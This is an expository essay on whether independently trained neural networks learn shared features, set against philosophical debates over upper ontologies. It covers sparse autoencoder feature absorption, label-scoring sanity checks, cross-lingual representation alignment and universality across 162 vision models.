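The researchers downloaded a "Clock" network and a "Pizza" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the group the researchers examined, and the points formed a disc. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave much the same result for both kinds of attention. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, learned a torus. However, adding the torus's first and third coordinates, and its second and fourth, flattens it into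 the disc.

Networks with this shared geometry can still learn different features. The group from the "Pizza" network had frequency 17 and the one from the "Clock" network had frequency 21, with 59 numbers on each circle. The neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52 at frequency 17, but 14 and 45 at frequency 21. The two groups therefore represent different numbers as similar, although they use them in the same way. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues renumbered the inputs to account for this difference before comparing the shapes.

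### Why broader units match better

Few neurons match one-to-one between networks trained from different seeds, but many single features have close partners, even in a network with another architecture. Selected groups of features also have similar arrangements, and small networks trained on the same task learn the same family of algorithms. Agreement increases from neurons to algorithms partly because the tests disregard more differences. Comparing groups of features does not depend on which direction represents January, and comparing algorithms does not depend on which numbers are neighbours on the circle.

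Much of the mismatch at the narrower levels also appears between networks that differ only in their random seed. The argument from differing standpoints does not predict this. Thomasson's point about endless divisions fits better, because several sets of neurons or frequencies can serve a task equally well. But the alternatives are far from endless, since Chughtai and colleagues could describe all the circuits their networks learned as members of one family.

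### When any two networks would match

Defenders of upper ontologies say that schemes that seem to conflict can be views of one structure. In Cassidy's example, the class of mothers can be derived from the relation between mother and child, but not the other way round. Similarly, flattening the torus gives the disc but loses information, so the torus can't be recovered from the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that universality may mean that networks learn either one shared shape or a linear projection of it.

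Their suggestion can be tested because it rules something out. Any linear projection of the torus is a term that depends on $a$ plus a term that depends on $b$. Each of its coordinates $F$ must therefore satisfy

$$F(0,0)+F(a,b)=F(a,0)+F(0,b).$$

The Clock fails this test. On a 12-hour clock with $a=b=6$, its first coordinate gives $1+1=2$ on the left and $-1-1=-2$ on the right, so finding a true Clock in the first layer would have refuted the suggestion. The suggestion still needs a lower limit, because a network that ignored $b$ entirely would also have learned a projection of the torus, but it could not add.

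The claim that two networks learn matching features becomes unfalsifiable if any function may be used to convert one network's activations into the other's. With 59 numbers there are only 3,481 possible inputs. As long as each network produces a different list of activations for every input, a lookup table can do the conversion perfectly, even if neither network has been trained. Accountants could likewise match the headings in one company's American and international accounts item by item without finding a rule that works for another company.

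Allowing only rotations is much stricter, but the standard for success matters too. In the post *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann counts features as the same if some rotation matches the two networks' spaces, and would give up the claim for a pair of large models if rotating the activations failed to improve the reconstruction. But leaving the space unchanged is itself a rotation, so the best-fitting rotation can hardly do worse, and unrelated networks would probably pass too. A more demanding test would fit the rotation on some texts and measure how well individual features match on others, then require a clearly better match than the same procedure gives for untrained networks.

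## Whether it matters that the most general categories cannot be defined

Researchers can match features between two networks without defining the features, but critics of upper ontologies see undefinable terms as a serious weakness. A definition explains a term through more basic and better understood terms. For example, a triangle is a flat figure with three straight sides. An upper ontology starts from the most basic terms, such as object and process, so nothing more basic is left to define them with.

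The encyclopedia article that Schuman shared contains a related objection, which is that the more general a concept is, the less likely it is to reduce to logic and the more likely people are to accept it without noticing. If so, two ontologists who both use the word "object" may have no way to check that they mean the same thing.

### Aristotle on being

Aristotle had a more exact argument about the most general term of all. In the *Metaphysics* he argued that being is not a genus, meaning a kind that divides into narrower kinds, or species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines the argument, using the definition of a human as a rational animal:

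1. A definition names a genus (animal) and a differentia (rational), which separates one species from the others in the genus.
2. The genus is true of the species but not of the differentia. A human is an animal, but rationality is not an animal.
3. Suppose that being were a genus. Some differentiae would then have to divide it into species.
4. By step 2, being would not be true of those differentiae, so they would not exist.
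5. But every differentia must exist. So being is not a genus.

Aristotle's ten categories therefore have no genus above them, and none of them can have a definition of this kind.

The argument depends on Aristotle's view of how definitions work. In modern logic, anyone can define the top category in one line:

$$\text{Entity}(x)\leftrightarrow x=x.$$

If we define an entity as anything identical to itself, then everything is an entity, including differentiae. The definition is correct but nearly useless, because it doesn't distinguish anything from anything else.

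General terms are not always the hardest to define, either. Any finite set of definitions must leave some terms undefined or be circular, but the undefined terms need not be the most general. "Red" is specific, and nobody can define it for someone who has never seen it. "Process" is much more general, but the upper ontology DOLCE defines it, as *Word Tagging with Foundational Ontology Classes* (2018) explains. DOLCE calls anything that is spread out over time a perdurant. A perdurant is stative if adding two of them gives another of the same sort, as two sittings add up to a sitting. A stative perdurant is a state if every part of it fits the same description, and a process if some parts do not. Sitting is a state because every part of a sitting is a sitting, while smoking is a process because some parts of a smoking are not smokings. Terms like "part" and "time" remain undefined.

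### Managing without definitions

Ontologists often explain their basic terms by example. *DOLCE* (2023) gives a table, a person, a cat and a planet as examples of endurants, which are wholly present at each moment. Its examples of perdurants are a tennis match and a conference talk. Most readers could then classify a bicycle and a wedding, though they might disagree about a flame.

Edmund Husserl's test for categories doesn't need definitions either. In "This tree is green", replacing "tree" with "chair" leaves a sentence that makes sense, but replacing it with "careless" doesn't, so "tree" and "careless" belong to different categories of meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that one could separate kinds of things in a similar way, since a table can be round but a Thursday can't.

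Axioms are a stricter method. An ontology can leave its basic terms undefined and give rules that connect them. In DOLCE, endurants exist in time by participating in perdurants, and perdurants happen by having endurants as participants. Roughly, in symbols:

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Endurant}(x)\rightarrow\exists y\,(\text{Perdurant}(y)\wedge\text{In}(x,y))\big),$$
$$\forall y\,\big(\text{Perdurant}(y)\rightarrow\exists x\,(\text{Endurant}(x)\wedge\text{In}(x,y))\big).$$

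A program can reason with these rules without definitions of the words, but the rules don't fix what the words mean. If someone swapped the words "endurant" and "perdurant" and read "In" backwards, both rules would still hold. They would also hold for employees and employment contracts. Further axioms rule out more unintended readings, but may never rule out all of them.

Cassidy accepts that some terms have no definition and wants to keep their number small. In the discussion that Schuman started, he proposed a foundation ontology of primitives, basic terms that people can use to specify all the others. People would need to agree only on the primitives. Brunnbauer asked whether adding primitives would cause problems. Cassidy replied that existing programs would be unaffected, because they never refer to the new ones. That is true as long as the new axioms don't restrict the old terms. For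 example, adding "location" with the rule that every entity has one would cause problems for a database of numbers, which have no location.

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka looked for primitives in ordinary language. Her semantic primes are meanings that every language can supposedly express and that nobody can explain in simpler words. She listed 14 in 1972, and the list has since grown to 65. It includes "something" and "happen", which are about as close as everyday words come to object and process. Critics doubt that the primes are universal. Daniel Everett reported that Pirahã, a language of the Amazon, has no words for numbers or for "all", although "one", "two" and "all" are on the list. Supporters can reply that a single word may express several primes, but this makes the theory harder to test.

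### Features without definitions

A neural network never has to define a feature. Researchers identify one by finding which inputs activate it and what changes later in the network when they strengthen or remove it. They can compare both across networks without describing the feature in words. For example, Wang and colleagues matched features in Pythia and Mamba by comparing activations on the same text, and other researchers have translated between text encoders without using the same texts. Two networks can therefore share a feature that nobody can define, and the objection gives no reason to expect that they won't.

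The objection also treats the most general terms as the most basic, but a network often builds its more general categories from simpler features. InceptionV1 builds its car feature from window and wheel features, which it builds from simpler shapes. If building one feature from others counts as defining it, the chain of definitions ends with the image's pixels rather than an indefinable category.

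Language models can also use a distinction consistently in their writing without defining it well. Köhler and Neuhaus (2024), in *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, questioned ChatGPT 3.5, an early model. It reliably separated objects from occurrences, and a person from that person's life, which puts it on one side of the dispute that divided the IEEE group. Its definitions were less reliable. It defined physical entities as those with a tangible, material existence and abstract entities as those without one, so everything should be one or the other. Yet it sometimes wrote that shadows lack such an existence but are not abstract. It also gave conflicting answers about whether glaciers are objects. These results are evidence about the model's text, not its features, and that text reflects distinctions made by the people who wrote its training data.

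A feature for being, the category that includes everything, would be no use to a network. It would have the same activation for every input, so a constant could replace it. Researchers also couldn't match it between networks by correlation, because correlation with a constant is undefined. The categories of object and process don't have this problem, since each applies to some things and not others.

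### What a label can show

Definitions matter again when researchers want to describe a feature in words. A dictionary can have more than 100,000 directions, so they usually have a language model write the descriptions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a typical procedure. A language model reads the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and describes what they have in common. It then uses only that description to judge whether each of 20 new passages activates the neuron, as half of them do. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing would give 0.5. Neurons in a small ordinary network scored 0.565, and neurons in a network designed to have few of them active at once scored 0.866.

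A high score for a feature's label doesn't show that training produced the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). In many cases, especially with larger models, the labels for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models. One likely reason is that a random network still gives each word its own list of numbers, so some directions respond to a single word, and a label like "the word 'river'" is accurate. When the researchers gave the trained model new random numbers each time a word appeared, the labels scored close to chance.

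Labels for a random network can therefore be correct descriptions of patterns in the text. The trained models differed in how widely their features applied. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy,

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of a direction's total activation that falls on word $t$. A direction that responds only to "river" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. In random models it tended to stay low. The usual score doesn't measure this difference, although it matters a great deal to anyone looking for general categories.

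Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the autoencoders instead of the network. They fixed some parts at random values, or required each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Labels for these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. However, the 0.8 rule still left plenty of room to learn, because a direction can satisfy it and have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to its starting point ($0.8^2+0.6^2=1$).

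Labels do carry some information about which features are reproducible. In the study by Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-5 could tell stable directions from unstable ones with 88% accuracy using only their descriptions. The stable directions more often stood for broad groups of meanings, so if anything, more general features were more likely to recur.

### How specific features absorb general ones

A label can also be right about most cases and wrong about a few. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how the language model Gemma-2-2B represents the first letter of a word. One direction in an autoencoder's dictionary seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", even though the model could name that word's first letter. On "short", a direction specific to that word was active instead.

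To find the direction that carried the information about the letter, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples. The "short" direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the cosine for "starts with S". But it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much. Setting it to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for the letter S, but had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the part that lay along the probe's direction. For that word, the specific direction carried the information about the first letter in place of the general one, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption.

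The penalty on coefficients causes absorption. As with the blue square, one combined direction incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones, so the autoencoder learns a direction for "short" that includes "starts with S" and switches off the general "starts with S" direction for that word. In a simulation with four known features, an autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one of them occurred only alongside another. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer directions active at once.

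They could detect the gaps because spelling determines which words start with S. A researcher who wanted to check a direction for "object" would first have to decide which words count as examples, and the probe would learn only from those.

### Looking for "object" and "process"

Absorption is a particular problem for the most general categories, because almost every object is also something more specific. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that an optimal dictionary cannot have a feature that is active only when another one is. Every labrador is a dog, so "labrador" and "dog" cannot both appear with their ordinary meanings. The dictionary can instead have a direction for each breed, or one for labradors and another for all other dogs. Dorrell concludes that this kind of splitting is probably not evidence that the network lacks a hierarchy.

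Very common properties have another disadvantage. Suppose a property has strength 1 on 60% of inputs and is absent from the rest. Suppose also that the autoencoder can add a constant to its reconstructions. If it leaves the constant at 0, it needs a direction for "present", which adds 0.6 to the average penalty on activations. If it sets the constant to 1, it needs a direction for "absent", which adds only 0.4. A dictionary might therefore contain a direction for "not an object" but none for "object". Dorrell also shows that a property that varies in strength splits into two opposite directions if it is active more than half the time.

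In some conditions the general direction wins. *HiPACE* (2026) gives a formula for this, and a simple comparison of costs leads to the same result. Suppose that $k$ kinds of fruit are present at once, and each differs from a shared "fruit" direction by an amount $\alpha$. Using only "fruit" takes one direction but leaves a squared error of $k\alpha^2$, while using the specific fruits takes $k$ directions. If each direction in use costs $\lambda$, "fruit" is cheaper when

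$$k\alpha^2+\lambda<k\lambda,\qquad\text{or}\qquad\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

With three fruits and $\alpha=0.5$, $\lambda$ has to be above 0.375. With only one fruit, the first inequality can never hold, so the specific direction is always favored. General features might therefore be more likely to remain in dictionaries for photographs, which often show several things at once, than in dictionaries for single words.

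*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) tested six kinds of autoencoder on representations of images. For most kinds, it linked a general feature to a specific one if the general feature was usually active whenever the specific one was. On the image representations from CLIP, one kind of autoencoder gave no hierarchy, and only one gave a hierarchy with many features beyond the second level. In one example, "birds" included angels as well as chickens, which in turn included roosters, hens and eggs. In another, "pool" covered both swimming pools and billiards, presumably because CLIP had learned from captions.

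They also found a softer kind of absorption, in which the general feature stays active but weakens as the specific one gets stronger. Even their most general examples are far narrower than "object". They discarded overly dense points in the hierarchy as noise, which could have removed any feature general enough to connect to most of the others.

Researchers can design autoencoders to favour general features. Matryoshka autoencoders, for example, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, so the first few directions have to reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that these autoencoders recovered the features best in artificial data with known features and deep hierarchies, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. But when Grandien and colleagues tried nested dictionaries on images, the features were mostly abstract and formed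 no clear hierarchy.

Principal component analysis may be a better tool for finding general distinctions. It finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most after that, and so on. Suppose a network represents four words like this:

| Word | Activations |
|---|---|
| labrador | (2, 1, 0) |
| poodle | (2, −1, 0) |
| hammer | (−2, 0, 1) |
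| saw | (−2, 0, −1) |

The first principal component separates the animals from the tools. A sparse autoencoder would have a lower sparsity penalty with a separate direction for each word ($\sqrt5\approx2.24$) than with one direction for "animal" or "tool" and another for the specific word ($2+1=3$). It would therefore have no direction for the general distinction that principal component analysis finds first.

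*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports this pattern in real language models. Successive components separate branches of WordNet's hierarchy of meanings, starting with the broadest divisions. The paper traces the pattern to how often words appear near each other, and Husserl's substitution test relies on a related property.

Earlier evidence of such hierarchies was weaker. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represented categories such as "animal" as vectors and found that perpendicular directions reflected the hierarchy. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this result is trivially true in spaces with many dimensions.

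None of these studies tests for "object" or "process" directly, but researchers could use DOLCE's examples to train a probe on one network to separate words for things like tables and planets from words for things like tennis matches and talks. They could then transfer the probe's direction to a second network, using a map fitted on unrelated text, and check whether it sorts new words correctly. They wouldn't need a definition of "object" to do this, though they would have to decide how to label unclear cases such as glaciers.

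## Where human language and learned representations differ

A probe for "object" has to be trained on words that people have already sorted, but critics of upper ontologies argue that English words are a poor guide to the categories an ontology needs. In their view, human language is only one of many possible conceptual maps, and an arbitrary one. If a network's features were like words, networks with different training might divide up the world as differently as languages supposedly do. That prediction depends on how much languages actually differ and on whether features behave like words.

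### How closely words match across languages

*Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compares the words for 1,010 common meanings across 781 pairs of languages drawn from 41 languages. It represents each word by an embedding learned from the word's contexts in that language's Wikipedia.

To compare the English "beautiful" with the French "beau", for example, the method finds the 100 meanings whose English words are closest to "beautiful" and checks whether their French words are similarly close to "beau". "Colourful" has a similarity of 0.55 to "beautiful", but "multicolore" has a similarity of only 0.22 to "beau". The method then starts from the French neighbours instead and averages the two results:

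$$a(c)=\tfrac12\Big[\operatorname*{corr}_{n\in N_1}\big(s_1(c,n),s_2(c,n)\big)+\operatorname*{corr}_{n\in N_2}\big(s_1(c,n),s_2(c,n)\big)\Big].$$

Here $s_1(c,n)$ is the similarity between the first language's words for the meanings $c$ and $n$, and $N_1$ contains the 100 nearest neighbours of $c$ in that language. These are some of the averages over all pairs of languages:

| Meaning | Alignment |
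|---|---|
| The best-aligned words for numbers, times and close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| food | 0.42 |
| wind | 0.38 |
| dog | 0.37 |
| sad | 0.32 |
| water | 0.28 |
| move | 0.14 |
| feather, branch | 0.12 |

Even within English, the average alignment between embeddings from two different collections of text was only 0.53, so 0.37 for "dog" is a closer match than it seems.

Thompson and colleagues found that concreteness had no significant effect on how well word meanings match across languages, though one would expect animals, plants and other concrete things to match best if words simply labelled natural divisions in the world. The best matches came from tightly organized systems, some of which people invented. Counting in tens is a convention, but once a language adopts it, the relation between "five" and "ten" is fixed. The Danish word for 70 retains a trace of an older convention,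 since it comes from "three and a half twenties", and irregular number words like this one align slightly less well with other languages than regular Danish ones do.

Prepositions were among the worst-aligned words. This is a problem for anyone who wants to base an upper ontology on words, because prepositions express very general relations, such as being in something.

Languages aligned better if they had a recent common ancestor, or if their speakers had similar cultures or lived near one another. Together, these factors accounted for about 36% of the variation in alignment. Cultural similarity mattered most for words about food, time, animals and the body. Thompson and colleagues conclude that neither a fully universal nor a fully relative view of meaning fits their results, which are also compatible with universal semantic primes.

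An earlier study by Youn and colleagues found no such influence of culture. It compared which meanings share a single word in each language, as "seven" and "week" do in Hungarian. Thompson and colleagues also found no effect of culture with a measure of this kind, but they argue that it is a poor guide to how people use words. It explained much less of the variation in people's ratings of Dutch and English translations than their own measure did, although their measure's correlation with those ratings was only 0.33.

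Later work supports the influence of culture but not the result on concreteness. In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis et al. (2023) studied Wikipedia in 35 languages and essays that 38,500 speakers of those languages wrote for English tests. Concrete meanings varied less than abstract ones, although both varied with cultural and geographical distance. Meanings also varied less within a domain than between domains. For instance, two languages might agree closely on how cats, dogs and wolves are related but less on how animals are related to food.

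### Few words, many features

A language has a limited number of words, so many words have several meanings, and Thompson and colleagues found that such words align less well across languages. This can make languages look more different than the concepts behind them. Suppose that a Hungarian network and an English one have the same two features, one for seven and one for week, at right angles. If the embedding of the Hungarian word *hét*, which means both, lies halfway between them, its cosine similarity to the English "seven" is only 0.71, even though the two networks' features are identical. Differences between languages are therefore weak evidence that networks' features will differ.

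The large number of features has the opposite effect and makes exact matches harder to find. Thompson and colleagues began with about a thousand meanings and a dictionary that paired the words. Researchers who compare two networks may have more than 100,000 directions in each and no dictionary to pair them, and the directions may not match one to one.

Features also come in degrees. People who label data have to decide whether a glacier is an object, but a network can represent it as weakly object-like. Two networks can then have similar activations for glaciers without sharing a boundary for the category "object". One source of disagreement among ontologists, where to draw such boundaries, therefore doesn't arise for networks unless a researcher turns a feature into a yes-or-no classifier.

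### Convention and optimisation

A word can stay in use simply because everyone else uses it, but training keeps adjusting a feature as long as some small change would reduce the error. This should push networks towards the same grouping of the inputs if one clearly predicts best. If several predict equally well, networks have no shared convention that would lead them to the same one.

*Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations* (Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola, 2021) studied how communities settle on categories. The experiment used a series of 1,500 shapes that changed gradually from one to the next, with no obvious boundaries. In each round of an online game, one player saw three shapes and typed a label of up to six characters for one of them, and a partner had to guess which shape it was. Some people played with the same partner throughout, while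 others played in groups of up to 50 and changed partners every round.

Separate pairs shared only 6% of their labels, and longer games did not make them more similar. Separate groups of 50 shared about half of their labels and drew similar boundaries between the shapes, although the groups never communicated with each other.

The explanation is partly statistical. Guilbeault and colleagues say that a label reaches critical mass when at least a quarter of a group think of it independently. Suppose 40% of people would call a certain shape a crab, and 2% would call it a sumo wrestler. "Crab" would reach critical mass in 64% of pairs and 99% of groups of 50, but "sumo wrestler" would in only 4% of pairs and almost no groups of 50. People thought of thousands of rare labels, so a pair could easily settle on one of them, but large groups filtered them out.

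A match between networks trained separately is more impressive than an agreement between two people who have been talking, because the networks cannot negotiate. But the groups of 50 did not negotiate with each other either. They matched partly because all their members were Americans whose first language was English, so the same labels were common in each group from the start.

Guilbeault and colleagues also showed that a common source can spread an unlikely label. In six groups of 24, they told planted players, who made up 37% of each group, to use rare labels such as "sumo". "Sumo" beat "crab" every time. These groups ended up sharing 58% of their labels, compared with 35% for ordinary groups of the same size. They agreed more because the researchers had planted the same labels in each group, not because those labels fitted the shapes better.

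### Shared training data

Training data could influence networks as the planted players influenced these groups. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that developers trained GPT, Llama, PaLM and other language models partly on Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Those three models also learned from Wikipedia and books. If two such models both have a feature for birds that excludes bats, each may have learned this division independently because it predicts the world well, or both may have picked it up from people who had already made it.

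Li and colleagues tested the effect of shared data by training pairs of small networks and varying the proportion of examples that both networks saw. They also varied how much the networks' tasks overlapped. Networks with more tasks in common usually share more data too, so to separate the two effects, the researchers made pictures that each contained a coloured shape and a digit, and changed only the labels. At one extreme, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the other, both learned to identify the shape, the digit and the colour.

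In nearly all experiments, similarity rose with overlap in data and with overlap in tasks, and it was highest when the networks shared both. Some of the similarity between large models is therefore probably due to shared data. But networks can also be similar without sharing any training examples. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on separate collections of face images had similar representations.

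Removing duplicate examples doesn't make two networks fully independent, either. If someone split the web into two halves with no pages in common, people with much the same categories would have written both. Image models have the same problem, since they share what Bosch and colleagues call a human-centric Umwelt.

### Models that learned different languages

Researchers can remove more of the overlap by comparing models that each learned a single language. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Extended Abstract for “Linguistic Universals”*, proposed training sparse autoencoders on such models and matching their features by correlating activations, but they had no results yet. In August 2026, they and two colleagues published *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, which compared the activations of such models directly. It did not match individual features, so that part of the proposal remains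 open.

The main experiments used small Transformers for nine languages. The models had the same design but separate vocabularies and training texts, and a check found at most 0.1% English in the non-English texts. The researchers gave each model translations of the same sentences. The average linear CKA between the models' last layers was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when the researchers paired sentences at random.

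For individual words in those sentences, the score was only 0.38, compared with 0.03 by chance. This could mean that the models represent the meanings of sentences more similarly than the meanings of words. But averaging over a sentence removes much of the noise in single-word activations, which may explain part of the gap.

The models' similarity also depended on which languages they had learned. English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64, and the grammatical difference between two languages best predicted their score. Five larger models from different research groups, each trained on a different language, still averaged 0.71. Differences between languages therefore seem to reduce the similarity without coming close to eliminating it.

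*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) suggests a reason for this. It treats language as the product of layered rules, with the upper levels shared between languages and the lower levels specific to each one. A sentence and its translation would then share a high-level structure, which models could represent similarly, but differ in the details. The theory also explains why related languages are more similar.

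CKA can't show that two models use their activations in the same way. Comparing people is even harder, because nobody can observe word meanings directly or move one from an English speaker's head into a German speaker's. Researchers can do something like this transfer with networks. In the August 2026 study, researchers fitted a rotation between each pair of models using several thousand translated sentences. On new sentences, the rotated activations were closest to those of the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation.

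The researchers then used the rotation to move a fact between models. Suppose the English model reads "The capital of France is" and the German model reads the same sentence about Japan. The researchers would rotate the English model's activations for "France" and use them to replace the German model's activations for "Japan". If the models represent countries in the same way, the German model should become more likely to answer Paris.

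In tests from English into five other languages, the inserted country's capital became more likely in 66% to 85% of cases. Random activations gave about 50%. Activations from the same model gave 76% to 98%, roughly the best that any translation between models could achieve. Without the rotation, the English activations did worse than random ones. The paper describes successful cases as flipping the model's prediction, but its measure only requires the inserted capital to become more likely, not the top answer. Even so, a rotation fitted to whole sentences carried usable information about particular countries.

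These results make it unlikely that shared documents or a shared vocabulary explain most of the similarity, but it could still come from categories the models inherited from people. The German and English texts describe the same countries, may include translations of each other, and come from people whose ancestors exchanged words and ideas for centuries. The models for less closely related languages are a better test, but even those models learned from people's descriptions of the world rather than by observing it directly.

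### What 162 vision models share

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for shared categories in networks that process images. They gave 162 vision models 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and recorded how similar each model's activations were for every pair of photographs. They then broke each model's table of similarities, $S$, into 50 dimensions:

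$$S\approx WW^\top,\qquad W\ge0.$$

Each column of $W$ is one dimension and gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. Two photographs count as similar to the extent that they have high weights on the same dimensions. For example, one dimension might have high weights for photographs of animals, and another for photographs of red things.

The researchers matched the dimensions of each pair of models one-to-one. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine similarity to its matches in the other models, corrected for chance. A score of 1 would mean that every model had the same dimension. The average was about 0.20 and the highest was 0.54, while repeated analyses of the same model typically gave 0.84. The models shared some dimensions considerably, but none completely.

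People found the most universal dimensions much easier to interpret. Raters looked at the photographs with the highest weights on each dimension and judged what they had in common. They saw no clear pattern for 78% of the least universal dimensions, but for only 4% of the most universal ones. Most of the latter grouped photographs at least partly by meaning. These dimensions describe how a model groups photographs, but they may not be features in the sense Barez and colleagues use, because nobody tested whether altering them changed the model's output.

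Mahner and colleagues found no reliable link between how universal a model's dimensions were and the model's size or ImageNet accuracy. Huh and colleagues would predict more convergence among better models, so this result counts against their view, at least for models like these. Mahner and colleagues also found that no single difference in architecture, objective or training data explained which models had more universal dimensions.

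A network's training goal still mattered when it was narrow. A set of 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained for a different visual task, scored well below the other models. Among these, networks trained to classify objects or scenes scored higher than those trained for tasks such as removing noise. In a separate comparison, the dimensions of a network trained only on faces were less universal than those of similar networks trained on varied objects. A network's training goal and data can therefore matter even though no single factor explains the differences among all 162 models.

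Networks can also share dimensions without any training. The researchers applied the same method to 79 architectures with random weights. These networks had an average universality of 0.223 when compared with one another, about as high as the trained models. They scored only 0.047 against the trained models, barely above the 0.030 for random noise. The untrained networks therefore shared dimensions that mostly differed from those that training produces. Their agreement came from the photographs and from similarities in how the networks process any image.

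In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) report a similar result for language models, with an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Wide layers can raise CKA by chance, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, both studies show why agreement between trained networks does not by itself establish that they learned the same thing from the world.

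Comparisons with animals can help because animals don't learn from human text or image labels. Mahner and colleagues used each model's dimensions to predict recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognizing objects, in two macaques. Trained models with more universal dimensions made better predictions, with a correlation of 0.74 between universality and prediction accuracy. Among untrained networks, the correlation was 0.06. The dimensions that trained models share are therefore somewhat related to activity in a brain that learned from a different source.

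The difference was much smaller for human judgements. People looked at sets of three photographs and picked the odd one out. Universality predicted how well both trained networks ($r=0.76$) and untrained ones ($r=0.67$) matched these choices. But the untrained networks matched only 35% of choices on average, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, while the trained networks matched 44%.

The brain results don't fully rule out a common human source. People chose the photographs and designed most of the models for tasks that people care about. Mahner and colleagues also examined nine models trained further to match human judgements of similarity. This training made eight of them more universal. The researchers see this as a sign that universal dimensions capture something about biological vision, but one would also expect this result if human categories were the common source.

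### Shared features can share errors

Agreement between independent sources is good evidence because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose two networks each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they agree, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2+0.1^2}\approx0.99.$$

If two networks repeat a source that is right 90% of the time, they always agree, and the probability that they are right is still 0.90, so the second network adds no evidence. If they repeat the source half the time and answer independently otherwise, the probability that they are right when they agree is about 0.94.

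A feature can embody a mistake, even though it isn't true or false in the way an answer is. If most books classed whales as fish, networks trained on those books might all develop a fish feature that responded to whales. The feature would accurately reflect how people used the word and would help the networks predict text, but it would also lead them to predict that whales have gills. Training more networks on the same books would produce more agreement without improving the category.

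Usama and Chang found that language models' activations were more alike on problems that few models solved than on problems that most solved. They used 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Average similarity, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), was 0.897 on problems that at most four of 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. A nearest-neighbour score showed the same pattern.

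This is not direct evidence of a shared misconception, because the models did not have to make the same mistake. Pairs of models had more similar activations when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). Usama and Chang think the models process difficult questions in a similar but uninformative way, then produce different outputs.

Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.89 on the easier problems and 0.76 on the harder ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, whereas there are many ways to reason about science or everyday life. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs a separate test.
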